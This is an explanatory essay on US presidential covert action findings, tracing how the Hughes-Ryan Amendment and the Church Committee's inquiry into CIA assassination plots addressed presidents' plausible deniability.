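# The president's signature on covert action findings, and whether it ends plausible deniability

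## What is a presidential finding, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A presidential finding is a document in which the President of the United States determines that a covert action meets the legal conditions for it. A covert action is a secret attempt by the government to shape events abroad. Except in emergencies, no agency may carry out or pay for one without a finding. The President signs the finding, and a signed copy goes to the chairmen of the House and Senate intelligence committees, through which Congress oversees the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Congress first required findings in 1974 and gave the requirement its present form in 1991.

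A presidential finding puts the President's name on the decision to carry out a covert operation, and was meant to make clear who was responsible for it. For a quarter of a century, American officials had planned operations abroad so that the United States could deny them. The same secrecy let presidents deny at home that they had known of an operation or ordered it. Sometimes the denial may have been true, because subordinates deliberately kept the details from the President.

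### Covert action

The U.S. Code, in *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". An operation must meet both parts of the definition. If the State Department openly funds a foreign radio station to influence opinion, it meets only the first part. The funding would be covert action if the CIA provided it through a front company so that listeners took the station for a local business.

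In *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, Radsan (2009), a former CIA lawyer, calls covert action a third option for American foreign policy, between diplomacy and combat. His examples include fixing foreign elections, planting stories in the foreign press, arming insurgents and helping American hostages escape. By his account, every President since the Second World War had ordered some form of it.

Spying is different from covert action, although the same agency often does both. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a report for Congress, explains that a clandestine operation conceals the act, while a covert one conceals the sponsor. A telephone tap, for example, is useful only while nobody knows of it. People will notice an explosion at a factory, so the secret is who caused it. The statute therefore excludes activities whose primary purpose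 is to acquire intelligence, and these need no finding.

Open military force falls outside the definition too, because the statute excludes "traditional military activities", a phrase it does not define. According to Cumming (2006), in *Covert Action*, another report for Congress, House and Senate negotiators in 1991 took the phrase to mean activities under the direction and control of an American military commander, connected with hostilities that are under way or expected, in an operation where the American role is apparent or the government will acknowledge it. A commando raid can therefore be secret and still need no finding, as long as the government acknowledges the war it is part of. Cumming also recorded that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some observers believed the Pentagon was conducting operations that met the definition of covert action, though defense officials denied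 it.

### Who is denying what

People use the phrase "plausible deniability" for two different arrangements. One is state deniability, in which the government runs an operation so that the United States can deny any part in it. In a hypothetical case, the CIA wants a friendly party to win an election in a small country, and a CIA officer sends the party money through a shipping firm based elsewhere. A local journalist discovers the payments. The American ambassador says the firm must have had its own reasons, and because no document connects the firm with Washington, the story goes no further.

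Suppose a bank clerk helps the journalist trace the money to the CIA, and the ambassador's story is no longer believable. But the CIA's director had told the President only that "our friends are getting some help", the President had nodded, and nobody wrote anything down. The White House announces that the agency acted without the President's knowledge, and the director resigns. Presidential deniability is the President's ability to deny having known of an operation or ordered it. In this case it remains after state deniability has failed, and it is aimed more at Congress and the voters than at foreign governments. Without a written record, even an honest investigator could not tell whether the President's nod was an order or the director had misread it.

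The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* traces state deniability to NSC 10/2, a directive of 18 June 1948 from the National Security Council, where the President's chief foreign-policy and defence advisers meet. A directive from December 1947 had given the CIA responsibility for psychological warfare. NSC 10/2 expanded covert operations to include sabotage, economic warfare and support for underground resistance movements, but excluded espionage and armed conflict by recognised military forces. It required officials to plan these operations so that "if uncovered the U.S. Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The definition refers to denial by the government as a whole and does not mention shielding a President from Congress.

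Officials began using plausible deniability to shield the president only later, and they did so gradually. The Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, concluded that officials had stretched the doctrine "to mask decisions of the President and his senior staff members". This conclusion appears in *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, a chapter of the committee's report on assassination plots.

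The approval process of the period made this easier because operations could be approved without a decision by the President. From 1955, a small committee called the Special Group, with members from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House, gave policy approval to major operations. Its chairman usually decided which of them needed the President's attention. According to State Department historians, the group and its successor approved 163 covert actions under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. These were the larger operations. The Church Committee estimated that the group and its successors had individually considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand CIA projects since 1961.

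There is reason to doubt how well any of this fooled foreigners. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *International Affairs* that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". They may well be right about states, but even when a government's involvement is obvious, people may be unable to prove the president's part in it. The finding addresses only the president's part. Because the document is secret, the government can still deny the operation to the rest of the world.

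### What a finding contains and where it goes

A presidential finding sets out the President's determination, required by the current statute, that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable U.S. foreign policy objectives and important to U.S. national security.

A finding can be very short. Carter's *Presidential Finding* on Honduras, from April 1980, has one sentence declaring the operation important to national security and ordering a report to Congress, followed by a brief entry in two columns, scope and description. The scope column contains only the word "Honduras". The description covers encouraging, supporting and training "appropriate elements" to resist subversion and terrorism sponsored by Cuba and others, promoting reforms at the same time, and spreading propaganda worldwide. Carter's name appears at the bottom.

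The text of Carter's finding gives no cost, recipient or end date. A CIA memorandum about a briefing for the staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee gives more detail. It mentions a cost of $500,000, and money and advice for women's groups and labour unions that would press the Honduran government for reform, an aim the CIA meant to hide from that government. Carter approved the general aim, while his subordinates chose the particular acts. This is a broad finding, and it proves less about any single payment or training course than a reader might expect from the President's name on it.

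The statute does not assign anyone to draft findings. Most proposals for covert action have started in the CIA. Its General Counsel wrote in a 1962 memorandum, quoted by the Church Committee, that the agency "must necessarily be responsible for planning" because officials elsewhere seldom knew what secret operations could and could not do. National Security Decision Directive 286, which the Reagan White House issued in 1987, describes the path from draft to signature in detail. A committee of the National Security Council reviewed each proposed finding, and its members could send the President their dissents. The council's legal adviser went over the draft with the President's counsel. The National Security Advisor then passed it to the President through the Chief of Staff. After the President signed, the council's executive secretary kept the record copy, and the Director of Central Intelligence,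 who then headed the CIA, received another.

A President can revise or revoke such a directive without asking Congress, so the procedure may differ between administrations. But under any similar procedure, half a dozen senior people will have seen a finding by the time it reaches the President's desk, and each can later testify that the President saw it too.

The President then reports the finding to Congress. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that he ordinarily notifies both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight people: the leaders of the two parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. If the operation later changes significantly, he reports the change in the same way, in a document called a memorandum of notification.

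The committees receive a finding but do not approve it. Congress made this explicit in 1980, as the State Department's historians note, when it wrote that the duty to keep the committees informed did not mean their consent was required. Members can object in private or try to cut off the money, but the President's is the only name the law requires on the decision.

### The order of events

Congress first required a presidential finding for CIA covert actions in December 1974, a month before the Senate created the Church Committee. The requirement therefore could not have been a response to the committee's discovery of CIA plots, as a familiar account claims.

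| Date | Event | Rule on the President's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1948 | The National Security Council issues NSC 10/2 | No statute requires a presidential decision |
| 30 December 1974 | President Ford signs the Hughes-Ryan Amendment | A finding, with nothing about writing or signature |
| 27 January 1975 | The Senate creates the Church Committee | No change |
| 14 October 1980 | Congress amends Hughes-Ryan | A finding still; reports now go only to the two intelligence committees |
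| 1987 | President Reagan issues Directive 286 | Written, signed findings, by presidential order |
| 14 August 1991 | Congress repeals Hughes-Ryan and replaces it | Written findings and a signed copy for Congress, by statute |

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment was one section of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1974*. Press reports about covert operations in Southeast Asia had prompted Congress to act. The Senate set up the Church Committee four weeks after Ford signed the law, going by the date in Today in Civil Liberties History's *CIA Gets Covert Action Authority*. So Congress did not yet have the committee's evidence about how presidents escaped responsibility, which may be part of why the amendment did so little to hold a President accountable.

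Hughes-Ryan barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the President found each one important to national security. An oral finding would have satisfied that wording. The State Department's note describes the law as allowing the money to flow only after the President "had signed a finding". Presidents generally did sign findings, as the Honduras document suggests, but the statute did not require a signature. Cumming reproduces the list of requirements that the negotiators of the 1991 law described as new, which includes both a written finding and the President's signature.

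Cumming wrongly dates the repeal of Hughes-Ryan to 1980. The U.S. Code records an amendment that year and repeal only in August 1991, and Reagan's 1987 directive cites the provision as binding law. Hughes-Ryan was therefore still in force during the Iran-Contra affair of the mid-1980s, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Throughout those years, the law required a finding for the CIA's covert actions but did not require that it be written down.

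The statutory duty to sign thus came more than sixteen years after the duty to decide. Congress evidently came to think that a signature added something. Before an operation, a President who has to sign may read the page more closely, ask what happens if the operation goes wrong, or refuse. Afterwards, the signed page almost certainly helps investigators establish who decided, provided somebody keeps it. The claim that signing makes presidents more careful needs evidence about their behaviour.

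## How did deniability let presidents avoid responsibility?

Deniability let presidents avoid responsibility because it left no reliable record of what they had ordered or what their subordinates had told them. In 1975 the Senate's Church Committee tried to find out who had approved CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. The minutes were vague, witnesses contradicted one another, and three of the four presidents concerned were dead.

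On 22 December 1974, the *New York Times* accused the CIA of massive spying inside the United States, as the CIA historian Gerald Haines recounts in *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*. The story set off the Church Committee's inquiry. The committee's interim report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (November 1975), is based on sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses and on files from the agencies, the White House and the presidential libraries.

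The committee found that American officials had started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Officials had also encouraged, or known about, coup plots that ended in the deaths of Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and General René Schneider of Chile. No foreign leader died in a plot that Americans had started. A president would want to deny an assassination more than almost anything else, and these cases show in detail how officials made denial possible. They were extreme operations, though, and may exaggerate how little presidents heard about ordinary ones.

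### From hiding the country to shielding the President

Officials who planned a deniable operation wrote little down and told few people, which hid the President's role as well as the country's. The Special Group, the committee that approved major operations, also protected presidents. *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* describes this group and its successor, the 40 Committee, as "circuit breakers" that kept covert action from reaching the Oval Office. If an operation was exposed, the President could point to other officials who had approved it.

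Officials needed a way to pass on a president's opinions about foreign leaders without recording that they were his. In August 1960 Gordon Gray, President Eisenhower's national security adviser, told the Special Group that his "associates" wanted firmer action in the Congo. Gray and the group's secretary later testified to the Church Committee that "associates" meant Eisenhower. The secretary said he used no other euphemism in the minutes.

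Information going up to the President could be just as indirect. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations in 1960, told the committee he supposed a director would tell a president about an assassination plot by hinting that something of the sort was going forward and giving as few details as possible. In Bissell's account, the President could then cancel the operation or approve it by saying nothing, and the director would have avoided "extracting from him an explicit endorsement".

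Some officers avoided discussing assassination with presidents altogether. Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell and later became director of the CIA, explained why in testimony that appears in the Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions*, a chapter of the same report. Senator Charles Mathias reminded him of the English king whose knights murdered Thomas Becket after he asked who would rid him of a troublesome priest. Helms agreed that a president might give an order that way. He added that any of his colleagues would have found it very difficult to discuss assassination with a president, because "we were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

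Helms also testified that plausible denial forbade CIA officials to go privately to the President about such a plot. Bissell, who held the same job immediately before Helms, assumed his director had done so. The two men disagreed about what the doctrine required, and a president who relied on it could not have known whether silence from the CIA meant that nothing was happening.

### Lumumba

Lumumba became prime minister of the Congo when it gained independence from Belgium in 1960. American officials thought he would open the country to the Soviet Union. On 18 August the National Security Council discussed him at a meeting Eisenhower attended. Robert Johnson, a council staff member who was taking notes, told the committee fifteen years later that the President had said something which "came across to me as an order for the assassination of Lumumba". Johnson remembered being shocked, but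 he could not recall the President's words and had come to wonder whether Eisenhower had meant only a political move against Lumumba. He was also unsure of the date, though the committee thought 18 August was the most likely.

The minutes contain no such order, but that is weak evidence that none was given, because the official running the council's staff that day said he would almost certainly have told Johnson to leave it out.

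A week later Gray told the Special Group that his "associates" wanted action, and the group agreed not to rule out considering any kind of activity that might help in "getting rid of Lumumba". The next day Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, cabled the agency's chief officer in the Congo that "high quarters" had concluded that Lumumba's removal must be an urgent objective. The cable, which did not mention killing, authorised up to $100,000 for crash programmes and allowed the officer to act without consulting headquarters if time was short.

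In September a CIA scientist brought poison to the Congo, told the officer to assassinate Lumumba and left him believing that the President had ordered it. The scientist believed this because Bissell had told him that the instruction came from "the highest authority". Bissell could not remember anyone giving him authority. He inferred it from the minutes and from Dulles's cable, and he was sure that Dulles had never told him outright that Eisenhower wanted Lumumba dead. Dulles was no longer alive to explain the cable. Each man had relied on the one above him, and the only high-level statements the committee found could have meant removing Lumumba from office rather than killing him.

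Eisenhower's aides denied that he had ordered Lumumba's killing. Gray said he had never heard the President contemplate it. Andrew Goodpaster, the White House staff secretary, was confident that he would have known of a proposal to assassinate anyone. The aides were loyal to a dead president, and the CIA men had an interest in showing that they had acted under orders, so neither side's testimony settles whether Eisenhower gave the order.

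Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official in 1960, thought Eisenhower might have said that the government must do whatever was necessary to get rid of Lumumba. Dillon thought Dulles could have taken this as permission and deliberately not asked Eisenhower to confirm it, because Dulles "felt very strongly that we should not involve the President directly". This explanation fits most of the evidence.

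The Church Committee found that Dulles had authorised the plot to poison Lumumba. It considered the chain of events strong enough to permit "a reasonable inference" that Eisenhower had authorised it too, but contrary testimony and unclear records kept it from making a finding. Nobody used the poison. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba early in 1961, and the committee found no evidence of American involvement in his death.

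### Castro

The committee found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965. In the best-documented plot, the CIA recruited American gangsters to get Cubans to slip him poison pills. Bissell and Sheffield Edwards, the agency's head of security, said they had briefed Dulles on this plot in the autumn of 1960, but only "circumlocutiously".

Edwards recalled that he avoided "bad words" when he briefed Dulles, the CIA's director. He called the plot "an intelligence operation" and described a line of contact running "from A to B to C". Dulles nodded, which Edwards took as tacit approval, and Bissell was certain that Dulles had understood. But a man who had helped write the CIA's own 1967 inquiry testified in 1975 that he thought such careful language made it less likely that Dulles had recognised an assassination plot. By the time of the briefing, the CIA's intermediaries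 had already contacted the gangsters and offered a price for Castro's death.

The committee thought it likely that Dulles knew of the plots and authorised them. Bissell guessed that Dulles had then told Eisenhower, and later Kennedy, in similarly veiled terms. Goodpaster called such a conversation "completely unlikely". He said that after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in the spring of 1960, Eisenhower insisted on fully and explicitly understanding any CIA proposal. The committee declined to adopt Bissell's guess as a finding because it would have had to assume that Dulles understood Edwards, that he went to the presidents alone, and that they understood him.

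Bissell had several chances to speak plainly about the plot. He was in the room when Dulles briefed Kennedy on covert action in Cuba, but neither he nor Dulles mentioned it. He also didn't tell the board that investigated the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

The next director, John McCone, may have known even less. In April 1962 the CIA revived the gangster plot under William Harvey, who reported to Helms, and again sent poison pills to Cuba. Helms did not tell McCone about the plot until August 1963, and then in a way that suggested it had ended before McCone took office. Helms told the committee he had not informed McCone earlier because the subject was sensitive, he assumed somebody had already approved the project, and he had never believed it would succeed. Harvey testified that in April 1962 it was too early to tell McCone, and that by that August it was too late because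 he had decided to end the operation.

Helms had no order to kill Castro and did not think he needed one. He said the Kennedy administration had told the CIA to get rid of Castro, with "no limitations put on the means". McCone insisted that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. Bissell, who had been under the same pressure as Helms, believed assassination would need formal and explicit approval.

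Helms's later conduct makes his reading of the order harder to accept. In 1970 President Nixon pressed him just as hard to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, but Helms did not take this as permission to kill anyone. He testified that the difference was that he had "already made up [his] mind" not to allow killing while he was director. The limits on what a president's words authorised therefore depended on the conscience of the official who heard them.

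The committee also blamed the people above the CIA. In May 1962 agency officials told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, about a plot to kill Castro and said it was over. By their account, he complained that nobody had consulted him but did not object to the plot itself. The committee found no evidence that he told them not to try again. No written order against assassination existed until Helms issued one inside the CIA in 1972.

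### Trujillo and Schneider

In the Dominican Republic, local dissidents planned to kill Trujillo and asked the United States for weapons. Senior CIA and State Department officials knew of the plan by January 1961, but neither agency mentioned it in the memoranda it prepared for President Kennedy in February. At the end of March, the CIA approved giving the dissidents carbines and asked the State Department's representative in the country not to tell his superiors. The White House did not learn of the transfer for several weeks.

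Kennedy certainly knew by early May that the dissidents intended to kill Trujillo. On 29 May, the day before they killed him, Kennedy cabled the American representative that the United States "as [a] matter of general policy cannot condone assassination". He added that if the dissidents succeeded and set up a provisional government, the United States would recognise and support it.

The committee noted that one could read the cable as a sincere objection, protection against a charge of complicity, or both. The President had put his position in writing, but his responsibility was still unclear, because a written record helps show who was responsible only if it contains a decision.

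Nixon's part in the Chilean case is much clearer. In September 1970 he ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office. He also told it not to consult the 40 Committee, so the body that usually stood between presidents and covert action played no part. Helms remembered Nixon's instruction as "a pretty all-inclusive order", according to Horrock's 1975 *New York Times* story on the committee's report, *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*.

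General Schneider commanded the Chilean army and opposed a coup. The CIA encouraged and armed officers who wanted one, knowing that they planned to kidnap him. CIA records show regular consultation with the White House up to 15 October. For the following week, the committee found at least one meeting listed in a CIA official's calendar, but no memorandum of what anyone said. On 22 October a group of plotters shot Schneider as he resisted being kidnapped, and he died three days later. The committee concluded that the CIA had by then withdrawn its active support from that group, and that no American official had authorised the killing.

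Nobody doubted that Nixon wanted Allende stopped, but the committee could not establish how much the White House knew about the methods used. Middle-level CIA officers had sent machine guns to Chile without asking even the official in charge of the operation, because they thought the original order covered it. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, testified that the policy of encouraging a coup had ended in the autumn of 1970, but the CIA official who ran the effort told the committee that, as far as he knew, it had never ended. The committee published its report without interviewing Nixon.

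### Five dangerous practices

The Church Committee identified five practices in these cases that it considered particularly dangerous. The first was extending plausible denial, which had been aimed at foreign governments, to the American government's own decisions. The committee wrote that a theory keeping elected officials at the edge of decision-making was "an invitation to error".

Officials also used euphemisms when briefing their superiors. The committee pointed out that these veiled briefings had contradictory aims, because the listener had to understand enough to give consent but too little to be responsible. It wanted subordinates to use "clear, precise, and brutally frank language", and superiors to demand it. The committee thought deniability may not have been the only motive. Some officials perhaps could not bring themselves to say "kill", and others may have sensed that their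 superiors did not want to hear it.

The committee's third concern was that subordinates could use general approval of a broad programme to justify specific acts, as when they treated an order to stop Allende as authority to deliver machine guns. They might then do things the President would have refused to allow. The committee also saw that a president could give vague instructions on purpose to escape blame for whatever followed.

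The committee called the fourth practice "floating authorization". Helms and Harvey had defended not telling McCone about the gangster plot by saying that Dulles had already approved it. The committee answered that circumstances and judgments change, so each new director or administration should have the chance to review important programmes.

The last practice was creating a capability for covert action without careful review. Early in 1961 the CIA began a project called Executive Action to develop a general ability to assassinate foreign leaders. Bissell mentioned it to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who raised no objection. Bissell later told Harvey that the White House had approved the project. The committee argued that an agency with such a capability is more likely to use it, and that its officers may mistake permission to build it for permission to use it. Bissell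 said he had not taken Bundy's words as approval for the plot against Castro, but the committee thought the exchange might still have spread the impression that assassination was allowed.

Clear language and fresh approvals would have prevented much of the confusion over Castro, but they would have done less about broad orders. A signed order from Nixon telling the CIA to keep Allende out of office would not have shown whether he had accepted the kidnapping of a general. Later laws dealt with some of these practices more fully than others.

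### What presidents should have known

The committee could not show what presidents had known, so it judged them by what they ought to have known. It wrote that a president has a duty to find out about major activities and to prevent those he does not want, especially when he has reason to think something similar has happened before. Even if their subordinates had failed to inform them, "the Presidents should have known about the plots".

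The committee called this a demanding standard, and it may seem unfair to blame a president for secrets that his officials kept from him. Helms learned that the Attorney General believed the gangster plot was over and did not correct him. When the Secretary of State asked about a later plot, Helms gave an answer he afterwards admitted was untrue. The committee responded by giving subordinates a matching duty to disclose their plans in full. It also stressed that it was not a court. The standard concerned political responsibility, and failing to meet it carried no penalty.

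There is still good reason to hold a president responsible for what he should have known. If he is responsible only for what he demonstrably knew, he gains by not asking, and his staff can protect him by not telling him. The broader standard removes that advantage. However, it doesn't establish what he actually decided, and voters might reasonably judge a president who ordered a killing more harshly than one who failed to supervise the CIA.

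### Did deniability serve presidents?

No one could prove that a president had ordered an assassination. The Church Committee saw two possible explanations. A president might have given the order and the evidence then disappeared, which is how deniability was meant to work. Or the approval system might have been so loose that the CIA acted without a president's order. After a long investigation, the committee could not tell which was true.

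If the CIA did act alone, deniability did not help the President. On 22 November 1963, the day Kennedy was assassinated, a CIA officer offered a poison pen to a Cuban who was willing to kill Castro, while an emissary from Kennedy was meeting Castro to explore better relations. Kennedy might have been pursuing both policies at once, but the committee found no evidence that he had authorised the plots. If he had not, his subordinates were putting his diplomacy at risk without his knowledge.

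The secrecy also made it harder to clear a president of blame. If Eisenhower never meant to have Lumumba killed, a plain written decision would have protected his reputation better than minutes about his "associates" did.

The House of Representatives ran its own inquiry in the same period, under Otis Pike of New York. The Pike Committee held that the CIA had been responsive to presidents and was not out of control. The Church Committee came close to agreeing in its final report of 1976. It described the tools of intelligence as the presidents' "to use and sometimes to abuse", and added that the President was the only elected official in the chain of command over the intelligence agencies.

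The Pike Committee's view fits Chile best, since Nixon gave the order himself. It probably fits the Congo, where the CIA acted within days of hearing how strongly Eisenhower felt. Even in Cuba, Helms thought he was carrying out the President's policy. But an agency can be responsive to a president's aims and still choose methods he has never heard of. Deniability encouraged this by letting presidents press for results while giving the officers who chose the methods a reason not to report them. A president could benefit from not knowing the methods even if he hadn't planned to be kept ignorant.

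### The case for keeping state deniability

None of this shows that the United States should admit its covert actions to the world. President Ford's administration argued against admission when it tried to stop the committee from publishing its report. In a paper released by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group, White House aide Jack Marsh set out the views of Kissinger, the CIA and other officials. They believed that officially acknowledging assassination plots would have "an appalling and shattering impact in the international community" and give America's enemies something to exploit. Ford chose the option of having no report published.

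The argument has some force even where a foreign government already suspects the truth, because it can ignore a rumour but may have to respond to an official admission. Exposure can also endanger people. The CIA's director, William Colby, asked the committee to remove the names of about a dozen individuals for their safety.

The committee thought it naive to believe that anyone could hide American sponsorship of an operation as large as the Bay of Pigs invasion. It also found that officials were more likely to act recklessly when they believed nobody would learn of their decisions. Senator Frank Church, the chairman, told President Ford that citizens must hear about their government's mistakes to correct them. The committee published the report on 20 November 1975. Three months later, Ford signed an order forbidding government employees to take part in political assassination.

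Ford objected to publishing the record, which is not a reason to keep the President out of the decision. The committee also distinguished between concealing the American role from other countries, whatever its merits, and extending the doctrine to the government's own decision-making, which it called "absurd". Keeping a clear record does put state deniability at some risk, because a Senate committee may obtain the papers and publish them, as this one did. Without such a record, the committee could not establish whether a president had approved a killing.

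## What did the Hughes-Ryan Amendment require, and what did it leave out?

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 required the President to decide on covert action himself by placing a condition on CIA funding. It did not settle how he should record the decision, what counted as a covert operation, or how soon Congress had to be told of one.

### Chile and the votes of 1974

Reports about Southeast Asia had already unsettled Congress. Then, in early September 1974, the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA had worked against Salvador Allende in Chile. The story came from secret testimony that CIA director William Colby had given to a House subcommittee. Few in Congress had known much about the operation. Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* cites a later count by the Church Committee's staff, which found that the CIA had told members of Congress about only eight of its 33 covert projects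 in Chile.

Representative Michael Harrington had earlier proposed, on 1 August, limiting CIA operations meant to "manipulate and intervene in the internal affairs of foreign countries". He complained that the agency chose which members of Congress to brief.

In September Senator James Abourezk went further and proposed barring every government agency from paying for any activity abroad, except intelligence gathering, that broke American law or the law of the country concerned. Since bribing a politician or arming a rebel is illegal almost everywhere, the ban would have ended most covert action. The Senate defeated the proposal in October by 68 votes to 17. Several opponents agreed that Congress needed more control but said they knew too little to vote for a ban. Senator Howard Baker doubted that any senator could tell "whether or not covert operations are being properly conducted, or conducted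 at all".

Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa offered an alternative that met this complaint. The government could continue covert action, but the President would have to find each operation vital to the country's defence and describe it to the committees responsible for intelligence. Hughes called his amendment "only a beginning" and a temporary arrangement. Representative Leo Ryan of California introduced a similar measure in the House.

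Congress adopted the House wording, which created two of the law's later gaps. Hughes's draft had referred to "covert action operations" and applied to every agency, but the enacted text referred to "operations in foreign countries" and applied only to the CIA.

The amendment reached President Ford as a small part of a $2.7 billion foreign aid bill. In the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Enrolled Bill Report S. 3394 Foreign Assistance Act of 1974* (1974), the budget office's summary covers Turkey, Vietnam and Cambodia at length and first discusses the CIA on its seventh page, just before human rights and UNESCO. No agency advised a veto. Colby recommended that Ford issue a statement that covert activities "must be rigidly controlled and I am exerting that control". With that statement, Ford would have publicly accepted responsibility for covert action on the day the law took effect,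 but the CIA informally withdrew the suggestion before he signed the bill on 30 December.

### The sentence Congress enacted

The main provision is a single sentence that begins with a bar on spending. The bar covered money appropriated under "this or any other Act" and spent "by or on behalf of" the CIA, so the agency could not avoid it by drawing on a different budget or paying someone else to run the operation.

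The bar did not apply to activities "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence". The word "solely" made this exception narrow. The CIA needed no finding to pay a foreign journalist for documents, but it needed one if it also paid him to plant an article, because the payment then had a second purpose.

The amendment barred spending on an operation "unless and until the President finds" that it met the law's test. The finding therefore had to come before the spending, which left no obvious room for a retroactive finding, one that purports to approve what has already happened. The President also had to make the decision himself. The 40 Committee could still advise him, but its approval no longer released the funds.

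The president had to make this judgment about "each such operation." Congress did not define how large an operation could be, and presidents later used that freedom.

The standard was easy to meet. Hughes had wanted to require the President to find an operation "vital to the defense of the United States", but the enacted text required only a finding that it was "important to the national security". A President who wanted an operation would almost certainly think it important, so the law constrained him mainly by requiring him to reach that conclusion himself rather than leave it to a subordinate.

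The President also had to report "a description and scope" of the operation to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". According to Radsan, defenders of presidential power held that a report could be timely after the operation had begun, while those who sided with Congress answered that only advance notice was timely, because Congress cannot cut off money for something already finished. The grammar favours Congress, since the money could not be spent until the President had both made the finding and reported the operation. But if every report had to come first, the words "in a timely fashion" would have added very little.

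Another clause suspended these requirements during a declared war or while the President was using his powers under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat without a declaration of war.

### Why Congress used the budget

By attaching a condition to the CIA's funds, Congress could regulate covert action without first settling whether a President could order it on his own authority, an argument Congress might have lost. Presidents claimed that the Constitution put them in charge of foreign affairs, and Congress cited constitutional powers of its own. Cinquegrana, who worked on intelligence policy at the Justice Department, thought this debate was unlikely to end, but Congress's control of spending was much harder to dispute.

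The CIA's own legal position strengthened this approach. No statute expressly authorised the agency to conduct covert action. In 1947 its general counsel concluded that it could do so if the National Security Council gave the order and Congress provided the money, according to *The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA*, by Bruemmer and Silverberg, two CIA lawyers. If the authority depended partly on appropriations, it was hard to argue that Congress should have no say in how the agency used them.

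Until 1974, secret spending depended on the signature of the CIA Director rather than the President. Radsan quotes the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, under which the agency accounted for confidential spending "solely on the certificate of the Director", and auditors had to accept that certificate as a sufficient voucher. Hughes-Ryan left this rule in place but required a decision by the President before money was spent on covert action.

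The amendment gave CIA officials a reason to ask the President for approval. Before 1974, an officer who wanted to spare him the decision could accept a nod or a colleague's assurance that somebody had approved. Once the amendment passed, paying for an operation without a finding meant spending money that Congress had forbidden the CIA to spend, so a director who shielded the President from the decision put his own agency at risk.

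Hughes-Ryan was meant to end the President's ability to deny knowledge of a covert action. Radsan concludes that it did, but this overstates what the text guaranteed. If a President had approved an operation aloud and later denied it, investigators would have faced the same problem as the Church Committee, except that Congress might by then have received a report.

### What the law left out

The law did not require a finding to be written or signed, so a President could make one in conversation, and could stop signing findings without breaking the law. The duty to report partly made up for this, because someone had to tell Congress about the operation and say that the President had approved it. But the law did not entitle the committees to see a document with his name on it.

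The law also did not define covert action. Read literally, it covered almost everything the CIA did abroad, secret or open, except spying. In October 1977 the Justice Department advised the executive branch to read the law broadly. Under that reading, any CIA activity meant to affect a foreign nation's attitudes or policies needed a finding, even if the CIA's part took place inside the United States. So did secret CIA help for an operation the government openly acknowledged.

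The CIA had already told the House's Pike Committee in January 1976 that it did not seek findings for liaison with friendly intelligence services or for management and support work. Bruemmer and Silverberg defend this reading of the amendment, arguing that Congress could not have wanted the President to decide personally on routine logistical help for another department. The reading is sensible, but it meant the CIA and its lawyers often decided whether a question reached the President.

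The uncertainty also produced findings that probably nobody in Congress had intended. Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union gave a House committee two apparent examples in 1983. The CIA had helped El Salvador stamp voters' hands so that nobody could vote twice, and it had sent a psychiatrist to Italy to help officials understand the Red Brigades, the militant group that had kidnapped a former prime minister. Halperin thought neither was what anyone meant by covert action.

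The amendment required "timely" reports to Congress but set no deadline. Under President Carter, the CIA usually told Congress of a new operation within 48 hours, according to the State Department. But Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, later acknowledged three long delays, all related to the hostage crisis in Iran. He waited three months to report the mission that brought six Americans out of Tehran, where Canadian diplomats had sheltered them, and six months to report two operations that prepared for the attempt to rescue the hostages. Those two operations may have counted as intelligence gathering, which needed no finding. Radsan thinks Carter arguably broke the law over the first mission.

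The Hughes-Ryan Amendment covered only the CIA. In 1976 Senator Walter Mondale pointed to the Defense Department's part in covert operations in Chile, Laos and Cambodia. He warned that a President could defeat the purpose of oversight by moving such work to another agency.

Presidents largely closed this gap themselves, through executive orders. Ford's Executive Order 11905, of February 1976, called covert actions "special activities" and replaced the 40 Committee with an Operations Advisory Group, which had to hold formal meetings and make recommendations to the President. Carter's Executive Order 12036, of January 1978, reserved special activities for the CIA unless the President chose another intelligence agency, and implicitly extended the reporting duty to other agencies. Reagan's Executive Order 12333, of 1981, stated outright that other agencies needed findings too. Because these rules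 rested on executive orders, a later President could have withdrawn them.

### Findings under Ford and Carter

Ford signed a finding for a political operation in Italy on 4 December 1975. Scowcroft, his national security adviser, described it in *Suspension of Covert Action Program in Italy* as a three-stage programme costing $4.8 million. Ford told Colby to brief six congressional committees, which Colby did between 8 and 16 December. The following February, after press leaks and the fall of the Italian government, Ford approved a recommendation to suspend the programme and agreed that officials would have to ask him again before restarting it. Ford had approved the operation before the CIA spent anything on it, and the papers document both his approval and his decision to suspend it.

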